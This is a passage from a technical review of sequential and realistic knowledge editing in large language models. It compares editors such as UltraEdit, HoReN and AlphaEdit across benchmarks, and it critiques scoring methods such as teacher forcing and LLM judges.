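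Jung and colleagues' GLIME method applies a similar projection to ordinary gradient training, but it protects the directions of earlier updates instead of those of original facts. At each step it also retrains on three earlier edits and on examples of good and bad responses to unrelated prompts. After 743 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1, the model gave the new answer in its generated text for 67.0% of edits with GLIME, compared with 53.8% with AlphaEdit. GLIME preserved fewer unrelated answers, with a locality score of 13.3% compared with 18.7% for AlphaEdit.

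### WISE: a separate copy for the edits

WISE, a 2024 editor, keeps the original weights as a "main memory" and makes its edits in a "side memory", a copy of part of one layer. A router sends each question to one of the two. To reduce interference between edits, WISE divides them into groups and places each group in a different part of the side memory before merging them.

The copy has a fixed size, so edits still compete for its weights. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) found that WISE's reliability on Llama 3.1 fell from 83% after 100 ZsRE edits to 62% after 1,000. Locality stayed at 99% because the router sent unrelated questions to the original weights. Measured reliability also depends heavily on the scoring method. On the same model, Jung and colleagues reported 37.9% with teacher forcing and 7.3% when the model had to write the answer unaided.

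### RLEdit, UltraEdit and running normalization

RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train an editor like MEND's on whole sequences of edits. The model's current weights are the state, the editor's update is the action, and the reward depends on how well the edits work. Training also revisits earlier edits and penalizes large updates.

UltraEdit has no trained network. For each edit it takes the two vectors that MEND also uses, the key $h$ that enters a layer and the gradient $v$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Both RLEdit and UltraEdit rescale them using the mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of all the vectors seen so far. With $z$ for the two vectors joined together, each component becomes

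$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\,(\bar z_t - m_{t-1})$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of edits in the current batch, $N_t$ is the total so far, and $\bar z_t$ is the batch's average. If a component averages 2.0 over the first 900 edits and 3.0 over the next 100, its running mean rises to 2.1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 2.6 then becomes $(2.6 - 2.1)/0.5 = 1.0$. Subtracting the mean removes the shift common to all edits, and dividing by the standard deviation prevents components with large gradients from dominating.

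UltraEdit then solves a regression problem:

$$\min_\Delta\ \|\Delta H - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = VH^\top(HH^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $H$ are the keys. The columns of $V$ are the normalized gradients, multiplied by a negative step size and the squared length of the normalized key. The solution has the same form as MEMIT's, but with $\lambda I$ in place of the statistics on old keys. UltraEdit therefore has no term that protects particular old facts. It also skips the slow search for a target value. On Llama 3, Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit for UltraEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

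The table shows their results on that model after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. UltraEditBench is a set of over two million question-and-answer pairs from Wikidata. MALMEN is a trained editor for large batches, and StableEdit is Ma and colleagues' version of UltraEdit. "Specificity" is the score on unrelated questions.

| Editor | ZsRE: reliability | Generalization | Specificity | UltraEditBench: reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
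|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 40.6 | 34.2 | 37.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 41.4 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 63.3 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 | 88.9 | 85.5 | 69.1 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit remain effective through more edits than the older editors. Both also kept the model's scores on five simple language tasks roughly stable through 30,000 edits, while scores fell quickly with editors that lack running normalization.

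The specificity scores are less convincing evidence that unrelated knowledge stayed the same. On UltraEditBench, UltraEdit raised the score from 27.2 to 68.7, so a large share of the model's answers to supposedly unrelated questions must have changed. The answers improved, perhaps because the model learned the expected format from thousands of short factual answers. When Fang and colleagues compared answers with those of the unedited model, UltraEdit's locality on Llama 3.1 was only 54% after 1,000 edits.

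Normalization alone is evidently not enough. Ma and colleagues count MEND and MALMEN among the editors that use it, and both did badly on ZsRE.

### Why earlier edits might help later ones

Ma and colleagues tested how early edits affect later ones by applying the second half of a sequence of edits either after the first half or to a fresh model. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the second half worked better after the first half, even though one would normally expect early edits to make later ones harder.

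In their explanation, Ma and colleagues treat the gradients as draws from a distribution whose mean and covariance shift as editing changes the weights. The running statistics then amount to a Bayesian estimate of the changing mean and covariance, and earlier edits give the editor a better estimate to start from. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error in the estimated mean falls towards zero, but their bound on the error in the covariance levels off at a constant.

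They then split each update into a part specific to the edit and a part caused by error in the estimated mean. The error part shrinks as the estimate improves. The edit-specific part has a bounded expected size, and the expected overlap between the updates for two unrelated edits tends to zero, which makes the updates nearly orthogonal. Together, 200 orthogonal updates of norm 1 would move the weights a distance of about 14 (the square root of 200), compared with 200 if they all pointed the same way.

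Orthogonal updates therefore slow the drift but don't stop it. They can also interfere with each other's facts. If two edits share a key, the later one changes the layer's output for the earlier one, even when the change is in an orthogonal direction.

The proof's most important assumption is that the rate at which the gradient distribution shifts falls faster than $1/t$ after $t$ batches. Ma and colleagues describe a loop in which controlled updates keep this shift small, which keeps the statistics accurate and later updates controlled. However, the proof shows only that the updates stay bounded, not that they shrink, so it doesn't justify the assumption. The proof also assumes that all edits come from one fixed distribution, which may not hold when the kinds of facts that need editing change over time.

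Ma and colleagues checked the assumption about drift by tracking the running estimates, and found that they changed less and less. The formula for the running mean makes this almost inevitable. After 10,000 edits, a batch of 100 moves the mean only about 1% of the way toward the batch's average, however much the true distribution has shifted.

Ma and colleagues also tested StableEdit on Mistral without normalization. After 20,000 edits, reliability was 78.9% with normalization and 39.1% without it. They call this a collapse, but the edits without normalization had almost no effect. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the edited model's four other scores were within 0.03 points of the unedited model's. The step size, one millionth, was probably suited to normalized gradients and far too small for raw ones. The test therefore doesn't show that larger updates without normalization would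 ruin the model.

The prediction about direction has better support. On GPT-J, consecutive updates from UltraEdit and StableEdit were nearly orthogonal, while those from fine-tuning and from the versions without normalization were not.

Based on the theory, StableEdit makes some warm-up edits so that its statistics are reliable before the real edits begin, and it normalizes with the full covariance instead of treating each component separately. On Mistral, leaving out the warm-up lowered reliability by about two points, and leaving out the full covariance by about four. Warming up on medical facts worked almost as well as warming up on facts like those in the test, so the benefit doesn't depend on closely matching topics.

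### HoReN: matching stored edits by angle

HoReN, an editor by Fang and colleagues, keeps GRACE's frozen model and codebook but changes how it matches questions to stored edits, so that paraphrases match more often. It averages the vectors of the last part of the prompt and scales the result to length 1, so that only its direction matters. A stored edit applies if the cosine between this vector and the edit's key exceeds a threshold.

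Before matching, HoReN moves the question's vector $q$ a little towards the keys it most resembles:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,qK^\top), \qquad q \leftarrow \mathrm{normalize}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\mathrm{normalize}(pK)\big)$$

The rows of $K$ are the stored keys, and $p$ gives each key a weight according to its similarity to $q$. The number $\beta$ controls how concentrated the weights are on the closest key, and $\gamma$ controls how far the vector moves. Suppose the keys are (1,0) and (0,1), a paraphrase of the first edit gives $q$ = (0.8, 0.6), $\beta$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the vector moves to (0.88, 0.48). Its cosine with the first edit's key rises from 0.80 to 0.88, which would pass a threshold of 0.85.

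The step comes from Hopfield networks, associative memories that complete a partial pattern by moving it towards a stored one. Repeating the step many times would draw even unrelated questions towards stored edits, so HoReN applies it only once.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1, HoReN's reliability was 99%, its generalization 93% and its locality 99%. All three stayed above 89% after 50,000 edits. Fang and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the three scores. It stayed above 0.93 for HoReN but fell to 0.67 for UltraEdit and 0.51 for WISE. AlphaEdit fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000. Ma and colleagues' ZsRE scores for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 have a geometric mean of 0.57 after 20,000 edits. They made those edits in only 200 updates, which may explain part of the difference.

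ZsRE is a favourable test for HoReN because its unrelated questions have little in common with the edits, so a similarity threshold can easily separate the two. The three scores also do not measure portability.

### WikiBigEdit: half a million real changes

*WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tests editors on real changes to facts. It contains over 500,000 question-answer pairs from successive versions of Wikidata, grouped into eight time steps, and an automatic process can extend it. It also includes paraphrased questions, unrelated questions, and questions rewritten in the style of a character such as a detective or a pirate. About 17,500 questions combine two facts without naming the entity that links them.

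*WikiBigEdit* compares editors with two general ways of keeping a model current: retrieving facts when a question arrives, and continuing to fine-tune the model on new facts. Many editors could not handle the large number of facts, and in some cases the simpler alternatives worked better.

Editors with running normalization have since remained effective through all 500,000 edits. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Mistral, reliability after 500,000 edits was 71.8% for UltraEdit and 74.5% for StableEdit, compared with 39.1% before editing. On questions in a character's style, StableEdit scored 58.9%, up from 35.5%. After 20,000 edits, StableEdit had doubled reliability to 78.9%, but its score on questions that combine two facts had risen only from 29.9% to 37.2%. With these editors, long sequences of edits no longer destroy the model, but it can still repeat facts that it can't use.

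### Small edits in weak directions

Ren and colleagues are much more pessimistic about changing weights. Their theory concerns the vectors inside a model. Collect these vectors for $n$ ordinary inputs and find their principal directions $u_k$, the perpendicular directions that best describe how the vectors vary. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the vectors' typical size along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit shifts a vector by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

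$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the typical size in a direction where that size is 10, but ten times the typical size in a direction where it is 0.01. Models have very weak directions. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value was 57 million times the smallest. If successive edits all push the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

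The mathematics follows directly from the definition of $R_k$, but the theory doesn't settle whether distortion in weak directions harms the model. Ren and colleagues don't assume that those directions carry meaning, and they accept that a large $R_k$ doesn't imply a wrong answer. They call the framework a "falsifiable hypothesis". It assumes that each edit causes a small change and that the principal directions stay stable, which they expect to hold only for short sequences.

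As evidence, they report that reliability over a sequence of edits was lower when $R_k$ was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Since both $R_k$ and the damage increase as edits accumulate, the two would correlate even if neither caused the other.

A more serious problem is that part of what these measurements captured probably came from something other than the edits. For single edits to Llama 3.1, the average change in the vectors at layers 10 to 30 was the same to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although these editors compute different updates. The change averaged 9.00 at layer 30, then 0.53 or less at layer 31. A measure of overlap between the 2,000 strongest principal directions before and after editing was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. Accumulating damage wouldn't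 disappear after the second edit and return by the fourth.

### Weight edits against retrieval

Ren and colleagues' experiments are stronger than their theory. The models wrote free-form answers, and another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. This judge agreed with human judges on 96% of 250 cases. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 after the full sequence of ZsRE edits. SCR is the retrieval system that puts relevant stored text in the prompt.

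| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

ROME collapsed sooner than MEMIT. Its reliability fell from 73% after 10 edits to 2% after 50, while MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits and fell to zero after 1,000. AlphaEdit's reliability declined gradually, from 83% after one edit to 74% after 1,000.

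Locality scores are low for every method, but even the unedited model gets only 14.3%. The table scores answers against the dataset, although Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model. AlphaEdit's 8.4% therefore means that the edited model gets wrong at least four in ten of the questions the unedited model answered correctly. The score doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another.

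A separate check compared the generated text with the unedited model's. After sequential editing, GRACE reproduced 100% of the answers exactly, WISE 67.2%, SCR 46.0% and AlphaEdit 1.3%. This check counts a reworded answer as a change even if the meaning is the same, so 1.3% exaggerates AlphaEdit's damage. Still, SCR comes only third on this measure, and its good locality in the table partly reflects the different scoring.

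SCR's lead in portability is harder to dispute. Ren and colleagues also gave the edited models SCR's retrieved text, so that the edited and original models both had the new fact in the prompt. SCR scored 46.4% for portability with the original weights but only 26.8% with AlphaEdit's, so AlphaEdit's changes had made the model worse at using a fact in its prompt. However, SCR's reliability fell from 97.0% with 10 stored facts to 84.4% with the full set.

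SCR also did better on news-like events that involve several facts. With Llama 3.1, it scored 53.0% for portability, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit. Part of this gap may be because SCR stored the original description of each event, while AlphaEdit received separate triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it.

Models trained to reason before answering were also difficult to edit. In a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE was 46% after sequential editing, compared with 90% for SCR. Edited models often began with the new answer but rejected it later in their reasoning. After an edit placed the star Tau Herculis in the constellation "Hornax", the model treated Hornax as the star's name and returned to the true constellation, Hercules.

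Ren and colleagues attribute such failures to old knowledge that resurfaces during reasoning, but one of their main examples doesn't fit this explanation. An edit changed the father of Eteocles, a son of Oedipus in Greek myth, to the Frankish king Dagobert. The model rejected Dagobert and settled on Clovis I, another Frankish king, instead of returning to Oedipus. The edit had apparently linked Eteocles to Frankish history without establishing Dagobert as his father.

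The same model's results on mathematics suggest that weight editing doesn't always damage core abilities. Its average over five benchmarks was 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. The average fell to zero after 100 edits with ROME and after 10 with MEND.

### Editing time and answering time

A weight edit takes time once, while retrieval adds time to every question. Ren and colleagues measured 14.07 seconds per AlphaEdit edit and 0.83 seconds per answer afterwards. SCR, a retrieval method, stored facts almost instantly but took 1.75 seconds per answer with 1,000 facts in memory. AlphaEdit therefore makes up for its editing time after about 15 questions per edit. Making 1,000 edits takes nearly four hours, which AlphaEdit makes up after about 15,000 questions.

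Ren and colleagues conclude that no method is fast at both, but they didn't test UltraEdit. Ma and colleagues measured UltraEdit at 0.07 seconds per edit. At that speed, it would break even after about one question for every 13 edits, although the two papers used different hardware. Ma and colleagues argue that retrieval slows down roughly in proportion to the number of stored facts, but in Ren and colleagues' measurements, ten times as many facts made SCR's answers only about 5% slower.

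### Do the two theories conflict?

One paper reports that weight edits damage a model more as they accumulate, while the other reports that earlier edits can help later ones. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of editors. Ren and colleagues did not test RLEdit or UltraEdit, the weight editors that keep working over the most edits, so their conclusion that the damage is "largely independent of the specific editing algorithm" does not cover them. The two papers' results largely agree where their tests overlap. In both, MEMIT and MEND collapsed on ZsRE, and AlphaEdit kept most of its edits on Llama 3 models but practically none on Mistral.

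The scoring differs too. Ma and colleagues count matching tokens, and they acknowledge that this may not capture whether an edit has worked. By their scoring, an unedited Llama 3 gets 36.8% on ZsRE, while the similar Llama 3.1 gets 2.7% in Ren and colleagues' test. Jung and colleagues scored the same AlphaEdit edits both ways and got 88.2% with teacher forcing and 53.8% from free generation. UltraEdit's 90% might fall by a similar amount under free generation, and UltraEdit might not keep its lead.

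The two theories are mathematically compatible. Ma and colleagues bound the size of a weight update, while Ren and colleagues compare the resulting shift with the typical size of the vectors in each direction. A small update can therefore still cause a large relative change in a direction where the vectors are typically very small. But the steady growth that Ren and colleagues derive requires edits that push the same way, which nearly orthogonal updates would mostly avoid.

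StableEdit could bring the theories into conflict. Its full normalization amplifies directions in which gradients are usually weak, at the same point in the layer where Ren and colleagues look for fragile directions. If these were the same directions, their theory would predict more damage from StableEdit than from UltraEdit, yet StableEdit usually scored slightly better. The two sets of directions may well differ, and measuring $R_k$ after StableEdit's edits would test this directly.

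## 2024–2026: Realistic questions and stricter scoring

AlphaEdit's scores in Jung and colleagues' tests fell sharply when the model had to write its answers unaided. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, had already found similarly large drops for all six editors they tested. They scored each edit twice, once as editing papers usually do and once more realistically, as researchers test ordinary question answering. On their new benchmark, QAEdit, average reliability was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under the realistic scoring.

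QAEdit takes its 19,249 questions from Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). One question is about whom Grete Stern married. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and identified the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT need. Yang and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left 10,213 to 12,715 questions per model.

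The table gives each editor's average reliability on QAEdit across Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, which were released in 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The edits were made one at a time. FT-M fine-tunes a single layer on the words of the answer, and the ROME results are for its repaired version.

| Editor | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 57.8 |
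| MEND | 92.3 | 43.9 |
| ROME | 92.9 | 61.0 |
| MEMIT | 91.5 | 58.8 |
| GRACE | 99.1 | 1.6 |
| WISE | 96.2 | 12.0 |

Harder questions explain little of the drop in reliability. With the realistic scoring, average reliability also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The published abstract compares 96.8% with 38.5%, but 38.5% is the QAEdit average for Llama 2 alone.

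### One answer scored both ways

Under the usual scoring, the test prompt is the bare question used for the edit, and the model is given the correct earlier words as it answers (teacher forcing). The answer stops at the length of the target, and the score is the share of tokens that match the target. Under the realistic scoring, the prompt starts with "Please answer the question", and the model continues from its own words until it produces a stopping mark such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model then judges the whole answer right or wrong.

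Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Cairns in far north Queensland" when asked where Australia's capital is, and count each word as one token. With teacher forcing, the test goes like this:

| Words supplied so far | Target word | Model's prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Cairns | Cairns | 1 |
| Cairns | in | in | 1 |
| Cairns in | far | New | 0 |
| Cairns in far | north | north | 1 |
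| Cairns in far north | Queensland | Queensland | 1 |

The score is 4/5, or 80%. The model's mistake at the third word doesn't affect the later words, because the test replaces "New" with "far" before asking for the next word. Without that correction, the model would continue from "New" and might write "Cairns in New South Wales". Only two of the five words match the target, so the token score drops to 40%. A judge would give the answer zero, since it puts the city in the wrong state.

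Cutting the answer to the target's length can also hide mistakes that come after the target. If the model wrote "Cairns in far north Queensland, although the capital is Canberra", it would score 100% because only the first five words would count. Yang and colleagues found real answers of this kind. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

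### Which scoring choices matter most

To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues changed the scoring choices on Llama 3 while holding the others fixed. Arranged in sequence, their results show how reliability falls as each realistic choice joins the ones above it:

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
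| Stop supplying the correct words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the answer end naturally | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Excluding GRACE, the average loss is 6 points for the instruction, 15 for the end of teacher forcing, 8 for the judge and 25 for natural endings. Answer length therefore matters most, followed by teacher forcing. The published abstract calls teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the right answer. That fits these results if the effect of length counts as part of teacher forcing, which stops at the last word of the target.

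The contrast is much larger when the prompt is only the question. Without teacher forcing, the judge still accepted 100% of FT-M's answers when they stopped at the target's length. But the edits changed which words the model produced without teaching it when to stop, so when answers ended naturally, acceptance fell to 20.2% for FT-M, from 95.4% to 47.8% for ROME, and from 70.0% to 4.6% for WISE.

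The effect of the instruction in the prompt depends on how answers end. The instruction lowered every score when answers had a fixed length, but with natural endings FT-M scored 52.8% with it and 20.2% without it, apparently because the question-and-answer format helps the model finish its answer. GRACE is the exception, probably because the extra words move the prompt's vector outside the stored edit's radius.

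### How far to trust a judge model

The judge in these tests was GPT-4o-mini, which received the question, the target and the model's answer. Yang and colleagues say it agreed with human judgement better than exact matching did, but they don't report an agreement rate.

A language model used to grade answers can make systematic mistakes. It might give fluent answers higher scores, or miss a wrong detail in a long answer. It might also rely on what it learned in training instead of the target answer, especially when the edit is counterfactual. For example, if an edit changes Australia's capital to Cairns, the judge could mark "Cairns" wrong because it learned in training that the capital is Canberra.

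Such biases could not plausibly produce the whole gap. To make a true reliability of 96% look like 39%, the judge would have to reject about 59% of right answers. But when the answers to bare questions stopped at the target's length, the judge gave GRACE 99.2%, almost the same as the 99.6% from token matching. The judge also shows no obvious bias against false targets, since the average realistic score was higher on CounterFact, which consists of false facts, than on QAEdit or zsRE.

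The results for long answers are more doubtful, partly because the judge must fail any answer that repeats itself. One example in its instructions marks the names of Barack Obama's daughters as incorrect because the answer gives them four times. Such an answer would annoy a user, but the model has still produced the new fact. Some of FT-M's drop from 100% to 20% must come from this rule, so the drop is a poor estimate of how often the edit itself failed. Separate scores for whether the answer is right and whether it ends properly would show how much of the drop is due to the rule.

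Judge errors also matter more when two editors have similar scores. The judge in Ren and colleagues' experiments had an error rate of 4%. That rate is harmless when one method scores 70% and another zero, but it could reverse a two-point difference, especially if the judge errs more often on one editor's style of answer.

### A thousand edits under realistic scoring

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. Under realistic scoring, FT-M kept an average reliability of 40.5%. WISE scored 10.9%, GRACE 1.8%, and ROME, MEMIT and MEND practically zero. The study's text gives 9.3% as the average for all editors except FT-M, but its detailed results show that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%.

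Only some of these failures come from the accumulation of edits. ROME, MEMIT and MEND had reliabilities between 44% and 61% on single edits, so sequential editing caused their collapse. GRACE and WISE scored almost the same after 1,000 edits as after one, so accumulation does not explain their failures. When MEMIT edited Llama 3 in five batches of 20, reliability on the first batch started high and fell sharply with each new batch.

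The result for FT-M supports the view that editing papers had underrated fine-tuning, but the models that kept many of the new facts also lost most of the other knowledge tested. Locality after the 1,000 edits was 7.2% on Llama 2, 20.4% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama 3. FT-M's lead in reliability also depends on the model and the data. On Llama 3, it scored 22.9% on QAEdit, but only 1.3% on zsRE and 8.0% on CounterFact.

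The study shows that the usual scoring exaggerated the reliability of weight editors and of two editors with added memories. It didn't test in-context editors, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be better at answering questions, so it can't show how the tested editors compare with putting the new fact in the prompt. It also predates editors such as UltraEdit, which Ma and colleagues scored by matching tokens.

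### HalluEditBench: correcting mistakes the model really makes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) objected in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that many earlier tests asked for true facts without checking that the model had them wrong. Before any edit, a Llama 2 model scored 47.4% on a set of recent Wikidata facts, 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on a set of biographies. An editor's score of 97% on such data therefore includes some answers that were already correct.

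HalluEditBench starts with 143,557 Wikidata triples in 26 topics. It excludes questions with more than one right answer, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral each answered more than 12,000 of the remaining questions incorrectly. The benchmark uses about 2,000 of these per model, so reliability before editing is always zero. In one example, a model names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, and the edit changes this to Jakub Pachocki.

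FT-M had scored almost 100% on the older datasets but reached only about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's score also fell. Across the three models, the methods ranked roughly as follows, from least to most reliable: capped fine-tuning, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA (which trains small added matrices), an in-context edit and GRACE. The in-context edit stated only the new fact, without IKE's worked examples.

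Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to testing on real mistakes. This is probably not the main reason, because QAEdit also tests only questions that the model had answered wrongly, and editors still averaged 95.6% on them under the usual scoring. The unedited model's 37.5% on zsRE also seems to come from lenient scoring, since Ma and colleagues got a similar score for an unedited model by matching tokens. Starting from verified mistakes still helps, because any score above zero must then come from the edit.

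That guarantee covers only the exact question used in the check. Huang and colleagues also tested the same facts with paraphrases, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and reversed questions, and the unedited models got some of these right. Models edited with GRACE did worse than the unedited models on every one of these types, although GRACE had been best on the original wording. Only in-context editing clearly improved the average score.

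Results were similar on questions that took two to six steps. The unedited models answered some of them correctly, perhaps because they had memorized the final answers. Most editing methods lowered those scores, and the in-context edit raised them slightly at best. To test locality, Huang and colleagues included a type of question that CounterFact leaves out, about other facts concerning the same subject, such as who runs OpenAI. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the in-context edit changed more than 60% of these answers.

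HalluEditBench also tests whether the model keeps its new answer when challenged. After the model answers, the tester says the answer is wrong and asks again, for up to ten turns. In-context edits and GRACE did poorly. Edits with ROME and MEMIT were much more stable on Llama 3 and Mistral, but on Llama 2 every method's score fell sharply, so the base model matters at least as much as the editor.

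### From single facts to paragraphs

New information usually arrives as text, but even tests with realistic questions about single facts rely on someone having already reduced that text to a subject, a relation and an object. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well editing methods work when they are given a paragraph instead.

AKEW presents each update in three forms: a single triple, a paragraph that contains the same fact, and a list of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the paragraph. Two of its datasets take false facts from CounterFact and MQuAKE, and ChatGPT wrote their paragraphs. The third, WikiUpdate, contains real changes since April 2021 and uses the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. The table gives editing accuracy for Mistral on the CounterFact part. ROME and MEMIT need a marked subject, so they can't use a paragraph directly.

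| Method | Single fact | Paragraph | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| LoRA | 90.9 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| ROME | 76.0 | – | 6.5 |
| MEMIT | 80.2 | – | 10.4 |
| IKE | 95.2 | 75.3 | 44.6 |

IKE, the in-context editor, lost about 20 points when given a paragraph, while LoRA lost 85. On WikiUpdate, IKE still scored 92.3% from paragraphs, and LoRA scored almost zero. A model can retrieve a fact from anywhere in a text in its context, but training on the text mostly teaches it to reproduce the text.

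Extracting the facts first made IKE worse. One of AKEW's examples suggests why. The intended edit is about the head of government of the United Kingdom, but the paragraph is a biography of Rishi Sunak, so the extracted triples are all about Sunak: he was born on 12 May 1980, is a British politician and has served as prime minister. ROME would store them under his name, and since a ROME edit works in only one direction, a question about the United Kingdom wouldn't retrieve them.

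### UnKEBench and the editors built for long answers

UnKEBench, which Deng and colleagues introduced together with an editor called UnKE, requires the model to reproduce a long answer, not just a fact from a paragraph. Each of its 1,000 false texts comes with a main question, a paraphrase of that question, a reference answer and a list of questions about details.

A single replacement vector, as in ROME, can't encode a whole paragraph, so AnyEdit (2025) splits the target text into chunks of 40 or 50 tokens and finds a new vector for each chunk in turn. Two editors from 2026 also work chunk by chunk but choose the chunks less mechanically.

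Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, measure how uncertain the unedited model is about each token of the target. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability it gives to token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 1.39 when it is split evenly between four tokens. Names, dates and other content words tend to have high entropy, and editing methods get them wrong more often than words like "of". DynEdit moves forward in smaller steps through uncertain passages, so that more edits cover them, and gives uncertain tokens more weight in training.

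Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, look for places where a change costs little. ROME's formula showed that editing a common kind of key disturbs many others. In ManiEdit, $\Sigma$ describes how often keys point in each direction, and the smallest cost of shifting the output for a key $k$ by $R$ is

$$\frac{\|R\|^2}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k}$$

If keys have an average squared size of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the penalty for shifting a key of length 1 is nine times as large along the common direction as along the rare one. ManiEdit splits the text at tokens with unusual keys, where the penalty is lower. It also steers each update away from the keys of earlier edits, much as AlphaEdit steers updates away from the keys of original facts.

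These papers measure how closely the model's answer resembles the reference, not whether it is correct. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. The other main score, "BERT Score", compares meaning using a second language model, but the papers calculate it differently. DynEdit and *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) compare one vector for each whole text, while ManiEdit describes a token-by-token comparison.

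Neither kind of score suits a test of facts. If the reference is "Australia's capital is Cairns in far north Queensland" and the model writes "Canberra" instead of "Cairns", seven of the eight words still match, so ROUGE-L is 88%. Fu and colleagues report a real case in which AnyEdit fluently described a cartoonist but gave the wrong comic titles.

The table shows scores on UnKEBench for Llama 3. DynEdit's tests restored the model after each edit, while ManiEdit's made 500 edits in sequence.

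| Method | Edits | BERT Score | ROUGE-L | Paraphrase: BERT Score | ROUGE-L | Detail questions: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.4 | 25.5 | 71.3 | 25.3 | – |
| AnyEdit | 1 | 95.7 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 80.5 | 41.7 |
| DynEdit | 1 | 98.3 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 46.9 |
| AnyEdit | 500 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| GRACE | 500 | 73.0 | 34.3 | 70.1 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| ManiEdit | 500 | 76.2 | 37.3 | 75.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 |

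After a single edit, DynEdit reproduces the passage almost perfectly and also does well on the paraphrased question. Its score on questions about details is only about half as high. ROUGE-L penalizes a correct but wordy reply to a short question, so the share of right answers may be higher than 47%. Still, the gap is large enough to suspect that the model often recites the passage without being able to use its contents.

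ManiEdit's BERT Score of 76 is less impressive given that the unedited model scored 71 in DynEdit's tests. The two papers describe the measure differently, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable. But GRACE rarely responds to paraphrases, and its paraphrase scores in ManiEdit's tests (70.1 and 25.4) are almost the same as the unedited model's in DynEdit's (71.3 and 25.3). An unedited model would therefore probably score about 70 in ManiEdit's tests too. If so, ManiEdit's 500 edits raised semantic similarity by roughly five points and ROUGE-L by ten to twelve, while AnyEdit's much lower scores mean that the model had broken down.

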